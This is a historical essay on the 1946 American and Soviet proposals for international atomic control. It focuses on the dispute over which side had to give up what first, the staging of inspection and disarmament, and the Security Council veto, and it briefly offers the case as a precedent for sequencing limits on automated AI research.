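# The Baruch Plan dispute over who is bound first, and its use as a precedent for limits on automated AI research

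## The atomic monopoly of 1945 and the question of who gives up what first

In the summer of 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a way to rid the world of atomic bombs, but they disagreed about the order of the steps. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, presented his plan on 14 June in a speech reproduced as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once a system of international control was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty banning the possession, production and use of atomic weapons. Measures to ensure compliance would come afterwards, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official American history. Neither government accepted the other's order.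 The American plan had failed by early 1947, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Diplomats at the time used "control" to mean international ownership, licensing and inspection of atomic activities, which is much more than regulation. They used "prohibition" to mean a treaty ban on making, holding and using atomic weapons.

### What a bomb required and what the United States had

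The bombs of 1945 worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, in a chain reaction that releases a great deal of energy very quickly. Two materials could sustain such a reaction in a weapon. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest required very large plants. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, which hardly exists in nature and has to be made from uranium in a nuclear reactor, then extracted at a chemical plant. President Harry Truman (1945) said in *Statement Announcing the Use of the Atomic Bomb on Hiroshima* that the Hiroshima bomb had more power than 20,000 tons of TNT.

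Both routes start from uranium ore, so much of the planning in 1946 focused on mines. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a Los Alamos laboratory history, names Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia as two of the few known sources of ore good enough for weapons. A body that owned the world's uranium could in principle keep it from any secret bomb project, however much the project's scientists knew. By the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was far more common than anyone had thought in 1946.

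Besides ore and plants, a country needed the know-how to run the plants and turn their product into a weapon. Building reactors for electricity took much the same methods as making bombs, so sharing the peaceful technology would also help a country build a weapon sooner. Baruch told the Commission that, as a rough estimate, another country starting from nothing might need several years to produce a bomb. If it seized a working plant that an international authority had built on its territory, it might need twelve months, or less with secret preparation.

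In 1946 the United States alone had finished bombs and the plants to make more. It had spent about two billion dollars on the project. Britain and Canada had been partners in the work and shared the essential knowledge, but neither had a bomb. The American stock was small, a handful of weapons by Summerscales's account. The French atomic official Bertrand Goldschmidt judged in 1985 that it was still so limited when the UN talks deadlocked that the American government could not have hidden a significant number of bombs. This supports the American offer, since it suggests that outsiders could have checked whether the United States kept its side of a bargain. But the size of the stock was secret at the time, so Soviet officials did not have that reassurance.

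### Why the monopoly had a time limit

Few well-informed people expected the American lead to last. The basic physics was public, and scientists in several countries had understood before the war that a bomb was possible. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, count wartime bomb programmes in Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union as well as the United States. They note that the use of the bomb against Japan led the Soviet government to speed up its project and the British government to restart its own. The Soviet project drew on espionage inside Los Alamos.

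Estimates of how long the lead would last were guesses. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Henry Stimson (1945) estimated on 11 September 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four to twenty years to build a bomb. The lower figure turned out to be almost exactly right. He thought the date mattered less than the terms on which the Soviet Union got the bomb. He argued that if American diplomats kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviet Union would grow more distrustful and work harder to build its own, and the agreement that both countries would eventually need would become harder to get.

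Stimson's remedy required neither side to go first. He suggested a direct proposal to Moscow, after discussion with the British. The United States would stop improving and manufacturing bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. It would also impound its existing bombs, provided that all three governments promised not to use one unless all three consented. He had earlier wondered whether the United States could safely share anything with a police state, but had now decided that demanding political reform as a condition would only cause resentment. He admitted that the United States would be gambling on Soviet good faith, and that Soviet bombs might come a little sooner than otherwise. The memorandum's weak point is that it has little on inspection, and a promise to stop work is worth much less if nobody can see whether the other party has stopped.

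Stimson also warned against raising the matter at a large conference, where he expected loose debate and little Soviet interest. The American government took it to the United Nations anyway. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, later criticised that choice on similar grounds.

### From Washington to the General Assembly

The diplomatic groundwork took ten weeks. On 15 November 1945, Truman, British prime minister Clement Attlee and Canadian prime minister Mackenzie King issued a joint declaration in Washington (Truman Library, 1945). They stated that "no single nation can in fact have a monopoly" of the new weapons and called for a United Nations commission to propose what to do.

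The declaration already put safeguards before the sharing of valuable secrets. The three leaders offered to exchange basic scientific information at once with any country that would do the same. They would share detailed knowledge of the industrial uses of atomic energy as soon as "effective enforceable safeguards" against military use could be devised, but not before, because they thought that spreading it earlier might make the problem worse. Yet they conceded that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee that a determined aggressor would not make bombs. The declaration did not settle how good the safeguards would have to be to meet the condition, or who would decide.

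The foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed the proposal in Moscow, where they met from 16 to 26 December. The Soviet side had put atomic energy last on a long agenda. The Department of Energy's historians write that James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, was surprised that the Soviet ministers were willing to accept most of the text. The Soviets insisted on one change, that the commission answer to the UN Security Council in matters affecting security. The communiqué survives in the National Diet Library's *Incoming Message to CINCAFPAC* (1945), a cable to the American headquarters in the Pacific, and its text of the agreed resolution is almost word for word what the Assembly later adopted. The ministers invited France, China and Canada to join them as sponsors.

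The General Assembly passed the resolution on 24 January 1946, by 47 votes to none, with four of the 51 members not voting. It created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (from here on, the Commission), with one seat for each country on the Security Council and one for Canada whenever Canada was not on the Council. In the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* the members gave it four tasks. It was to make specific proposals:

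- for exchanging basic scientific information between all nations for peaceful ends;
- for control of atomic energy to the extent needed to keep its use peaceful;
- for eliminating atomic weapons, and other major weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
- for effective safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that complied against those that cheated.

The later quarrels were all about tasks on this list. The Soviet government wanted the third done first, while the American government made everything else depend on the second and fourth. The resolution does not rank the tasks. It calls for the Commission's work to proceed "by separate stages", each building the confidence needed for the next, but leaves the stages undefined. The Washington declaration had been a little more definite. It suggested starting with exchanges of scientists and scientific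 information, then moving to a full survey of raw materials. That sentence is missing from the Moscow text and the resolution. Read strictly, the resolution's passage on stages is about the Commission's own work of making proposals. In June, Baruch would cite it as support for bringing control itself into force by stages, a natural extension that goes beyond the passage's literal meaning.

The debate before the vote was mostly congratulatory. Byrnes told the delegates that science was the monopoly of no one nation, and Andrei Vyshinsky, for the Soviet Union, called the arrangement a realistic approach. The Polish delegate suggested that member states commit, in special national laws, to excluding atomic weapons from their armaments, and asked for the idea to go to the Commission. The Brazilian delegate hoped that the United Nations would declare the atomic bomb an illegal weapon at the first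 opportunity (UN General Assembly, 1946). An early ban therefore had some appeal outside the Soviet government five months before Gromyko proposed one, although neither delegate explained how anyone would verify it.

### The veto

The change that the Soviet ministers won in Moscow mattered because of how the Security Council voted. Five of the Council's eleven members at the time (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) held permanent seats. Under the UN Charter, as quoted in the United Nations' *Article 27*, any seven votes could decide a procedural question, but other decisions needed seven votes that included those of all the permanent members. Any permanent member could therefore veto a non-procedural decision by voting against it.

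Council members could disagree about which questions were procedural. On 10 July 1946 the Soviet delegate voted against letting Canada take part in a Council discussion of the Commission's first report, and claimed that the matter was not procedural. The Council's president still declared the invitation adopted, by nine votes to one with one abstention.

The Soviet government saw the veto as protection against being outvoted, since the General Assembly decided by majority and most of its members stood closer to the United States. By making the Commission answerable to the Security Council on security matters, the Soviet ministers gained a way to block measures they disliked. The Philippine delegate objected that the Commission was practically the Council under another name, so the Council would be reporting to itself. He compared the Assembly to a mother forbidden to raise her own child.

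Baruch also worried that a permanent member of the Security Council could sign an atomic treaty, secretly build bombs, and then veto any decision to punish it. He wanted no veto for states that broke their promises on atomic energy. This rule would have formally bound the United States as much as any other country, but the United States had more friends on the Council and so had much less to fear from a majority vote than the Soviet Union did.

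### Leader, rival and the order of concessions

In this report, the *leader* is the state that is ahead in the technology when talks begin, here the United States. The *rival* is the state that is behind and could catch up, here the Soviet Union. *Sequencing* is the order in which the parties to an agreement must carry out their obligations.

A woman wants to sell a guitar by post to a stranger in another city. She will not send it until he has paid, because he might keep both the guitar and the money. He will not pay until it arrives, because she might do the same. The sale can fall through even though both want it and agree on the price. If they lived in the same town, they could meet and swap the guitar for cash.

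Governments could not give up atomic bombs and put inspection in place at the same moment. A state can dismantle a small stock of bombs fairly quickly, while an international inspectorate needs time to recruit staff, survey mines and gain access to plants. A state also cannot take back know-how once it has shared it. Some party would be exposed for a while, and the schedule would determine which.

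Under a *rival-first order*, the rival accepts limits or inspection before the leader gives anything up. Under a *leader-first order*, the leader gives up its advantage before inspection is working. The American position was close to rival-first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that agreement on control "must precede any American reductions". The Soviet position was leader-first in effect, because the proposed ban applied equally to every country but only the United States had bombs to destroy. American inspection proposals also applied equally on paper, but they would have affected the Soviet Union more because it was the closed country with the secret project.

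A similar question about who accepts limits first now arises over the automation of AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to develop better ones. Writers on AI governance look to 1946 because, as Zaidi and Dafoe observe, it is a rare case in which influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up. A country ahead in automated research would likewise have to decide whether to ask for limits on its rivals before accepting any itself.

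## How the American plan ordered the steps

American officials worked on the order of the steps, which they called *stages*, for seven months before Baruch spoke. In every version the United States gave up its bombs at or near the end, so the drafters argued mostly about what had to happen before then and how to verify it.

### From Bush's memorandum to the Moscow draft

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had run the government's wartime research office, sent Byrnes a plan on 5 November 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe call it the first proposal to stress a staged process that ended with the United States giving up atomic weapons. The plan would begin with a United Nations agency to spread scientific information and give scientists free access to basic research. A UN inspection system would come next. As it grew, countries would exchange information about their raw materials and plants, and eventually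 the most secret practical know-how, promising to use it only for commercial purposes. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses last.

Under this order the United States would have shared its know-how while it still had its bombs. If the plan had collapsed just before the last step, the Soviet Union would have been much closer to a bomb, but the United States would have kept its arsenal.

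Byrnes also needed to know what to do with the bombs in the meantime. Within days, Bush and General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), gave a tentative answer in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*. They assumed that the United States would go on making the explosive material, but it could announce, at a good moment in the talks, that it would store the new material in bars for future power plants and not assemble it into bombs. Once an international inspection system was working, the United States would invite the inspectors to come and look. The only drawback, they wrote, was that the material could not go into bombs "without a period of preparation". In return, other countries would have less reason to fear a sudden attack. This scheme, which has no counterpart in Baruch's speech, would have given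 the Soviet Union something early, and the United States could have reversed the concession if the talks failed.

In December Byrnes adopted a modified version of Bush's plan. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he had earlier taken a harder line but changed his mind after he saw that the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets. A committee under State Department officials Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky prepared the draft he took to Moscow. The draft kept the stages but allowed one to begin before the previous one was complete.

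This change mattered because, in a strict sequence, one unfinished step holds up everything after it, so either side can stop the process by finding fault with a detail. Overlapping stages make that harder, but they may also require a country to give something up before it has seen the other side keep its earlier promises.

At Moscow, the Americans pressed for wording about stages. The Soviet ministers accepted it mainly in exchange for the Commission's close tie to the Security Council, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a Congressional Research Service study (Wu, 1972).

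### How a schedule got into the Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to study safeguards. Its members included Bush, Groves and James Conant, another senior science adviser. The committee recruited five consultants to do the detailed work. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its leading physicist. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority (the Authority). This international body would own or run all the dangerous activities, such as producing bomb material, and license countries to do safer work.

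The consultants had not planned to include a schedule. Wu recounts that their first draft said little about the order of the steps, except that a survey of raw materials had to come first. Acheson's committee wanted them to say more about the order.

Bush argued that if control arrived in one step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger military power the next day, because it had kept a large army while the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb. Acheson saw the early stages as a test of the other governments' intentions. If everyone was "playing pool" after the first phase, the Authority would go on to the next, and if not, it would stop. He also expected crises with the Soviet Union over other matters, any of which might wreck the plan partway through.

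Groves wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible, to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". Bush also wanted them to be clear, but Wu suggests he was thinking of foreign governments, which would trust the American offer more if they could see when the monopoly would end. A timetable that reassured Moscow about when the United States would disarm might well have alarmed the Senate. The committee settled for a general discussion without dates, so this was never tested.

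The consultants disliked even that. According to Wu, they were not naive about the Soviet government, but they thought it was bad tactics to write distrust into the proposal, and they feared that a schedule made in Washington would put other countries off. They wrote the new section anyway because somebody else would have written it if they hadn't.

The text of the new section is in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The consultants separated steps that had to come in a certain order for the system to work from steps that governments could arrange as they liked. Control of raw materials belonged to the fixed part. It was "the first job that the Authority must undertake", since an Authority that did not know where the uranium was could hardly tell whether anyone was diverting it. They left to negotiation the date on which the United States would stop or hand over each of its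 main assets:

- its supplies of raw material;
- the production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford;
- the finished bombs;
- the stocks of bomb-grade material;
- the bomb plant and laboratory at Los Alamos.

The charter might forbid some steps until a certain number of years had passed, or until the Authority certified that it had the raw materials under satisfactory control. The consultants believed that the order of the steps could decide whether governments accepted the system, but would not affect whether it worked. It was reasonable to leave the order to diplomats rather than engineers, but this gave the diplomats the hardest question, because the system could have controlled little without Soviet participation.

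In the letter that accompanied the report, Acheson's committee gave a separate, rough timetable for information, with four points at which the United States would have to disclose more. During the talks, other delegations would need enough theory to judge whether the proposals could work. When governments created the Authority, it would need most of the remaining scientific knowledge. Before running plants, it would need the industrial know-how. It would need the design of the bomb only at the end, when it took over research on explosives.

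The committee also estimated that the opening disclosure might save as much as one year for a well-equipped country that could otherwise build bombs in five. It doubted that any country besides Britain and Canada could work that fast, and thought that a slower programme would gain little from it.

### The promise of a "favorable position"

The consultants assured American readers that "should there be a breakdown in the plan at any time during the transition", the United States would be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons. They repeated this assurance near the end of the section.

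Their reason was that the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford would still be in Tennessee and Washington State even if they changed owners. During the transition, the Authority would not yet have built many comparable plants elsewhere. If the agreement collapsed, the United States could take back the buildings and start making bombs again with people who already knew how. The consultants expected secrecy to matter less as the stages went on, and the location of physical things to matter more.

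The promise covered only the transition. Once the system was fully working, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world to keep a rough balance, and if a country seized the plants on its territory, the seizure would warn the others. By then the American advantage would be mostly gone. The consultants accepted this because they expected the United States to lose its monopoly anyway. They wrote that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years, and that international control would probably only speed up the loss.

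The United States was making a real concession, but it could stop at any point and still be ahead. A Soviet official reading the same pages, which the State Department had published, would have noticed that nobody offered his country a similar promise. If the plan broke down after the survey, the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners its uranium and would still have no bomb. The consultants were writing for an American committee concerned with American security, which explains the omission but would have done little to reassure the Soviet government.

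### What Baruch made conditional on what

Baruch kept the main outline but was firmer about the final stage. His speech, in the text at Atomic Archive, sets three conditions for the United States to stop making bombs. Governments had to agree on an adequate system of control, including renunciation of the bomb as a weapon, and put that system "into effective operation". They also had to establish punishments for violators, which the Acheson-Lilienthal report had not asked for. After that, manufacture would stop, the United States would dispose of its existing bombs under the terms of the treaty, and the Authority would have full information on how to produce atomic energy.

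"Effective operation" comes much later than signature, since a treaty can be in force while the inspectorate has no staff. Baruch wanted the inspectors at work, the mines under supervision and the penalties ready before the United States gave up its supply of new bombs. A little later in the speech he repeated the condition in stronger terms, with control "becoming fully effective" and subject to American constitutional processes, which in practice meant the Senate. He did not define "adequate" or "effective", or name anyone to judge whether control met those standards.

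The order itself also poses a difficulty. Baruch wanted the Authority to have complete managerial control of plants producing bomb material in dangerous quantities, and to own what they made. Once that part of the system was working, the United States would have had no new material of its own to put into bombs. So either "effective operation" meant something less than the whole system, or American production would in effect have ended before Baruch's condition for ending it was met. He may have expected the charter to resolve this. He said it should fix the stages, or at least a way of moving from one to the next, and that the United States would yield control of its activities "to the extent required by each stage".

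The American delegation followed the speech with memoranda to the Commission, but Wu finds little more detail in them. In the first, the delegation proposed that the charter specify when, and on what conditions, countries would have to give up making and holding atomic weapons, but did not suggest a date.

The table below combines the American proposals and shows each party's *fallback position* at each step, meaning what it would still hold if the agreement collapsed then. The drafters discussed only the American fallback position, so the Soviet entries, and some of the American ones, are inferences from where the bombs, plants and knowledge would have been at the time.

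| Step | Fixed or open | The Soviet Union yields | The United States yields | Soviet fallback | American fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratify the charter | Fixed: the Authority cannot exist without it | A binding promise to accept inspection, and penalties without a veto | The same promise, plus theoretical information during the talks | Its own bomb project, perhaps slightly faster | All its bombs, plants and practical know-how |
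| Survey and control raw materials | Fixed: the Authority's first job | Secrecy about its uranium, then control over it; access for foreign surveyors | The same for its own ore; possibly accounts of what its plants produce | Its project, with its ore supply known to others | Bombs, and plants still running |
| Transfer plants | Open: governments negotiate the date | Any dangerous plants it has, and the right to build more | Ownership and management of Oak Ridge and Hanford | Any Authority plants on its territory | Bombs, and plants that it could seize back |
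| Stop making bombs | Fixed by Baruch to follow effective control; date open | Nothing new | Growth of its stock | Little changed | Existing bombs, and the means to resume |
| Dispose of existing bombs | Fixed by Baruch to follow effective control; date and method open | Nothing new | Its finished weapons | A much smaller gap with the United States | Experienced staff and plants on its soil, but no bombs ready |
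| Share know-how | Partly fixed: the Authority needs it before each new task, and bomb design comes last | Whatever its own scientists have learned | Industrial know-how, then bomb design | Knowledge that it keeps whatever happens | Experience, but no secrets |

Sharing appears in the table's last row, but some of it had to happen before nearly every other step. The schedule was nearly rival-first, because the Soviet Union's most sensitive concession fell in the second row, while the United States would give up its weapons in the fifth.

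### Who could do research on bombs

Baruch proposed giving the Authority the "sole and exclusive right" to conduct research on atomic explosives. With a licence, countries could continue other atomic research, including work with small reactors and radioactive tracers. But a national laboratory that worked on bomb design would break the treaty, even if it never produced a bomb.

Baruch wanted the Authority to do bomb research, even though its purpose was to get rid of bombs, because inspectors have to know what they are looking for. If a government found an easier way to make a bomb that the Authority had never thought of, the Authority's inspectors might not recognise the equipment. The line between safe and dangerous work would also move as scientists learned more. Baruch thought that only the best-informed organisation could keep redrawing it, so he wanted the Authority to lead the world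 in atomic knowledge.

The monopoly also made violations easier to identify. If governments could run dangerous plants for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found one would have to work out what it was for, whereas under the monopoly any such plant not run by the Authority would be a violation. Baruch made this argument about dangerous activities in general, and it applies to weapons laboratories, although a few theorists working on paper are much harder to find than a uranium plant.

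As written, the rule was hard on the United States, which had the best weapons laboratory in the world and would have had to close it or hand it over. But its effect depended greatly on timing. Acheson's committee had placed explosives research in the last stage, and Baruch gave no date for ending national research. If the ban had applied to everyone from ratification, Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they had built a bomb, which the Americans had already done. If it had applied only when the Authority was ready to take over, both countries could have continued their research for years.

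### The delegation's private doubts

On 22 August 1946 Baruch's delegation met in New York with the American officers on the Military Staff Committee, which advises the Security Council on military questions. The Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) contains the most candid discussion of the schedule among the American documents, and shows that important parts of the schedule did not yet exist.

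The officers and delegates could not assume that everyone meant the same thing by "stages." Admiral Richmond Turner pointed out that the General Assembly's resolution applied the word only to the Commission's own work. Senator Arthur Vandenberg had noticed this and demanded a clarification. Byrnes had then insisted that the Authority itself would be set up in separate stages, designed to keep a balance of security among the participants. Baruch added that Vandenberg and Senator Tom Connally had both been emphatic about this. Any treaty would need the Senate's approval, so the delegation had little room to offer a faster schedule.

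Turner then said that the United States had made "no definite commitment to destroy" its stock of bombs. It had proposed only to dispose of existing bombs at a late stage, under the terms of a treaty still to be written. He thought it might be dangerous that the public believed otherwise, and he wanted the opinion of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, before anyone promised more.

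Turner was right about the wording. "Disposed of" could mean dismantling the bombs and burning the material in power reactors, or giving them to somebody else. But Baruch had also told the Commission that the United States stood ready to "proscribe and destroy this instrument" if the world would join in a pact, so it was reasonable for listeners to expect destruction.

The delegates had not decided whether any atomic bombs should exist at all. John Hancock, one of Baruch's closest associates, said that their thinking on this had "not completely jelled." General George Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the Security Council. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another of Baruch's associates, doubted that other countries would accept this, and suggested that the bombs might pass from American trusteeship to a United Nations force and be destroyed only later. General Lyman Lemnitzer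 worried that in a world without bombs, the first country to build one secretly would have an enormous advantage. A colleague named Gordon replied that if nobody had bombs, everyone would get a longer warning. Someone else proposed dividing the components among several powers so that none could use the bombs alone, but others objected that a great power could veto their reassembly and that nobody could use such bombs quickly.

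Groves gave the only estimate of how long the transition would take, which was at least five years even if the stages overlapped. If a treaty had come into force at the end of 1946, the United States might therefore still have had bombs at the end of 1951, more than two years after the first Soviet test actually took place. The negotiators did not know when that test would come. But if the controls had worked, the Soviet government would have had to stop a project about three years from success, and the American monopoly would have lasted at least two years longer than it did.

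American officials also could not settle who would decide that a stage was complete. General Matthew Ridgway understood the American position to be that the United States would give up its bombs only after every nation had proved its good faith through every stage. Hancock replied that the United States could not make the decision "in our discretion alone", and that the treaty would have to state the conditions and who would judge whether they had been met. He expected some formula that left the decision to the Authority. Kenney preferred the Military Staff Committee, partly because it reported to the Security Council, where the United States would keep its veto. Eberstadt liked the idea for some conditions. Groves was less sure that it would work, since overlapping stages would be harder to certify and the committee would have to rely on the Authority's experts for technical facts.

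Kenney's suggestion fits poorly with the public American position that no country should be able to use a veto to escape punishment. The two are logically compatible, because deciding whether a stage is complete is different from punishing a country for cheating, but a Soviet diplomat would probably not have found the distinction persuasive. By the end of the year, the Commission's majority had instead recommended, in the passage that Wu quotes, that the Commission itself supervise the transition and determine when one stage had ended and the next could begin.

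### Whether to stop making bombs during the talks

The United States continued production while the delegates discussed ending it at some distant date. Some people thought this made the offer hard to believe, and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, had already complained to Truman about the order of the steps in the American plan. On 4 October 1946 Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised both Groves and Baruch, sent Hancock a classified memorandum on whether to stop production at once.

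Tolman advised against halting bomb production. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture” (1946)*, summarises his reasons. Tolman expected the Soviets to respond by claiming that production was continuing in secret, or that the United States had already built up a stock large enough to let it pause. He also thought that if the talks failed, a publicised halt followed by a publicised resumption would have "a serious adverse effect on international relations", perhaps leaving things worse than if production had never stopped.

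The prediction about Soviet reactions is plausible, but it is a weaker argument than it looks. If the problem was that nobody could verify a halt, the United States could have offered to let somebody verify it. Tolman himself noted that Soviet suspicions of secret production might help show why inspection mattered. Eleven months earlier, Bush and Groves had suggested almost exactly this when they proposed storing the material in bars and inviting inspectors, though only after an inspection system existed. The inspectors would have needed to be very thorough, since Groves said at the August meeting that he thought it would not be difficult to hide any of the Oak Ridge processes inside one of the larger American factories.

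The objection about resuming production is harder to answer. A government that halts production as a gesture will find it embarrassing to start again, and the other side, knowing this, may offer nothing in return. Stimson's earlier proposal for a matched halt would have avoided this problem, at least in principle, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop as well.

A pause would probably have done little to weaken the United States militarily. In a comment under his article, Wellerstein writes that the country had no assembled weapons through 1947, only bomb material and other components. He adds that it would hardly have been worse off if it had stopped assembling weapons while its plants kept producing material. He does not think such a halt would have prevented the Cold War, and is unsure whether Tolman knew how small the stockpile was.

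### Was there a hidden American veto?

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the plan contained a "hidden U.S. veto." The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would have given up little. If American leaders disliked how things were going, they could have abandoned the process partway and lost almost nothing. This argument is about incentives, so it can be right even if nobody designed the plan to give the United States a veto.

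Much of the American evidence supports it. The consultants promised the United States a favorable position at every point in the transition, so it could leave at any point without putting itself at a disadvantage. Baruch's tests of adequacy and effectiveness were so vague that a reluctant president could have called them unmet. Ridgway's demand for proof of good faith at every stage would have given such a president many opportunities to back out.

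Some details fit less well with the view that the survey came first to protect the American position. Baruch listed obtaining information on world supplies of uranium and thorium as "one of" the Authority's earliest purposes, so American ore would have come under the same rules as Soviet ore, even if the Soviet Union would have given up more in the survey. The consultants had also put the survey first in their original draft, because they could not see how to run the system otherwise. Acheson's committee made them think about protecting the American position only after that.

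The United States would also have made an early concession by disclosing theory that could have saved a fast competitor up to a year. It could never have taken this back, but the concession was fairly small. The consultants noted that every secret item they wanted to disclose during the talks had already been recommended for release, at once or eventually, by a committee of Manhattan Project scientists, even without an international agreement.

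The plan gave the United States no veto in the legal sense. If the Commission had the power to declare a stage complete, an American refusal to take the next step would have breached the treaty. Mexico's delegate wanted to go further. His amendment, on which the working committee had not agreed, provided that no government could veto the Authority's performance of its treaty duties (United Nations, 1946). But such a rule would not have removed any bombs from the United States, which could have broken the treaty and still been the only country with atomic weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe make the same point about Baruch's campaign against the Security Council veto, which they think probably had no strategic value because the only real penalty for a great power was the threat of war.

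"Easy exit" is therefore a better description than "veto". Leaving would have become harder as the Authority built plants abroad and learned American methods, and much harder once the bombs were gone. Leaving early would also have done diplomatic harm, if Tolman was right that merely resuming production would do serious harm. But on Groves's timetable, leaving would have stayed fairly easy for years.

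Baruch defended this arrangement to the Commission by saying that a country must have "more than words to reassure it" before it gives up a winning weapon. Governments had renounced weapons before without any means of enforcement, and it had not worked. In July Truman wrote to him that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it. In an October speech Baruch asked why America alone should disarm for the sake of good will.

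This is a strong argument against destroying the bombs as soon as the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union had the larger army in Europe and a secret bomb project. If the United States had destroyed its weapons and then found that inspection did not work, it could have rebuilt them, but only after a delay, and possibly during a crisis. A country that is ahead and keeps some protection until it can check on its rival is not necessarily bargaining in bad faith.

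However, a policy paper in the Department of State files, written after the Washington declaration, warned that American preeminence would "wane with the passage of time" and urged action before other nations had bombs of their own. If the American government insisted on near-certainty before each step, it risked losing its monopoly before it had an agreement.

Baruch also asked for more than his defence justifies. It gives the United States a reason to keep some bombs during the transition, but no particular reason to build more or to leave the test for disposal undefined. At one point he also wanted guarantees against biological and gas weapons, and "perhaps - why not! - against war itself". Taken literally, that demand would have postponed American disarmament indefinitely. The generals who met his delegation in August wanted to leave the other weapons for later since, in Groves's view,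 trying to cover them all at once would make the problem hopelessly complicated.

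## How the Soviet plan reversed the order

Baruch wanted the United States to dispose of its bombs only once a system of control was working. The treaty that Gromyko proposed on 19 June 1946 would have required the United States to destroy them within three months, before governments had agreed on any such system.

### The draft convention

Gromyko's text, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), has only three pages and eight articles. The main obligations are all in Article 1, which Gromyko quoted again two years later in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Each government that joined would promise:

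- not to use atomic weapons in any circumstances;
- to prohibit the production and storage of atomic weapons;
- to destroy all its stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months of the convention's entry into force.

The Soviet draft gave states six months to pass a national law with severe penalties for anyone who broke the convention. Some later accounts mistakenly give this as the deadline for destroying atomic weapons. The draft also made any violation a most serious crime against humanity, but it provided no court to try violations and no inspectors to discover them.

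The convention would last indefinitely, and any country could join. It would come into force once the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories had ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Council. It therefore could not have bound the United States before it bound the Soviet Union. Once in force, it was supposed to bind every country, although treaties normally bind only those that accept them.

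The draft leaves the veto intact without mentioning it. Any permanent member could have blocked the convention in the Council, or broken it later and vetoed the sanctions. Some delegates thought Gromyko wanted to leave punishment entirely to national courts, but he corrected them at a private meeting at the end of July, according to *Atomic Energy Control* (1946), a report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian. The Soviet plan assumed that the Council would act against violators and, if necessary, impose sanctions.

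### Who would have given up what

Article 1 treated all countries alike, but in 1946 it would have required them to give up very different things. The table below lists the steps in order. The fallback positions are again inferences from where the bombs, plants and knowledge were at the time.

| Step | The United States yields | The Soviet Union yields | American fallback | Soviet fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
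| Ratification | The right to build, keep or use bombs | The same right, so its project must stop short of a bomb | Its bombs, plants and know-how | Its secret project |
| Destruction, within three months | All its bombs, finished and unfinished | Nothing | Plants and experienced staff, but no bombs ready | Its project, which no outsider has seen |
| Penal laws, within six months | A new law | A new law | Unchanged | Unchanged |
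| Control, with no date | Access to its plants | Secrecy about its mines and plants | Plants and staff, plus some knowledge of Soviet sites | Its project, with its sites known |

Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation, thought the draft amounted to unilateral American disarmament, with nothing in return and no way to check that others were complying. He pointed out that a national law against bombs leaves each government to police itself, which is the opposite of international inspection.

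He was largely right, although the United States would have kept more than he suggested. The draft banned weapons but not the plants that made the material for them, so Oak Ridge and Hanford could have kept running for peaceful purposes. If the Americans had discovered Soviet cheating early, they could probably have built new bombs before the Soviet Union finished its first. The main danger was that cheating would stay secret until the Soviet Union had bombs and the United States had none.

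The lack of inspection would also have hurt the Soviet Union, which would have had no way to confirm that the Americans had destroyed all their bombs.

The draft also did not cover research, so a laboratory that designed bombs without building any would arguably have complied with it, though it would have violated Baruch's plan.

On the same day, Gromyko submitted a companion paper, the United Nations' *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946), in which he asked for two committees. The first he listed would arrange the exchange of scientific discoveries and of industrial methods for producing atomic energy. The second would prepare the ban and a system of sanctions. The American columnist Dorothy Thompson (1946), in *Russia's atom proposal is a step backward*, thought this order revealing, because the industrial methods included the know-how for making bombs.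 She also objected that the bomb was the "decisive sanction", and that Gromyko wanted to abolish it before anyone had found a replacement.

### The case for a ban first

Gromyko defended the draft before the Commission's control committee in late July. *Soviet's Proposal* (Otago Daily Times, 1946) reports that he asked why countries should stockpile atomic weapons if they all agreed that atomic energy should be used only for peaceful purposes. He cited the conventions against weapons such as poison gas as proof that governments could agree on a ban. He also expected a ban to improve relations between countries.

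The American delegation did not object to outlawing the bomb. It reportedly saw no difference in principle between the two plans and thought the Commission might well agree on the ban first. The dispute was over whether to have a separate treaty containing only a ban.

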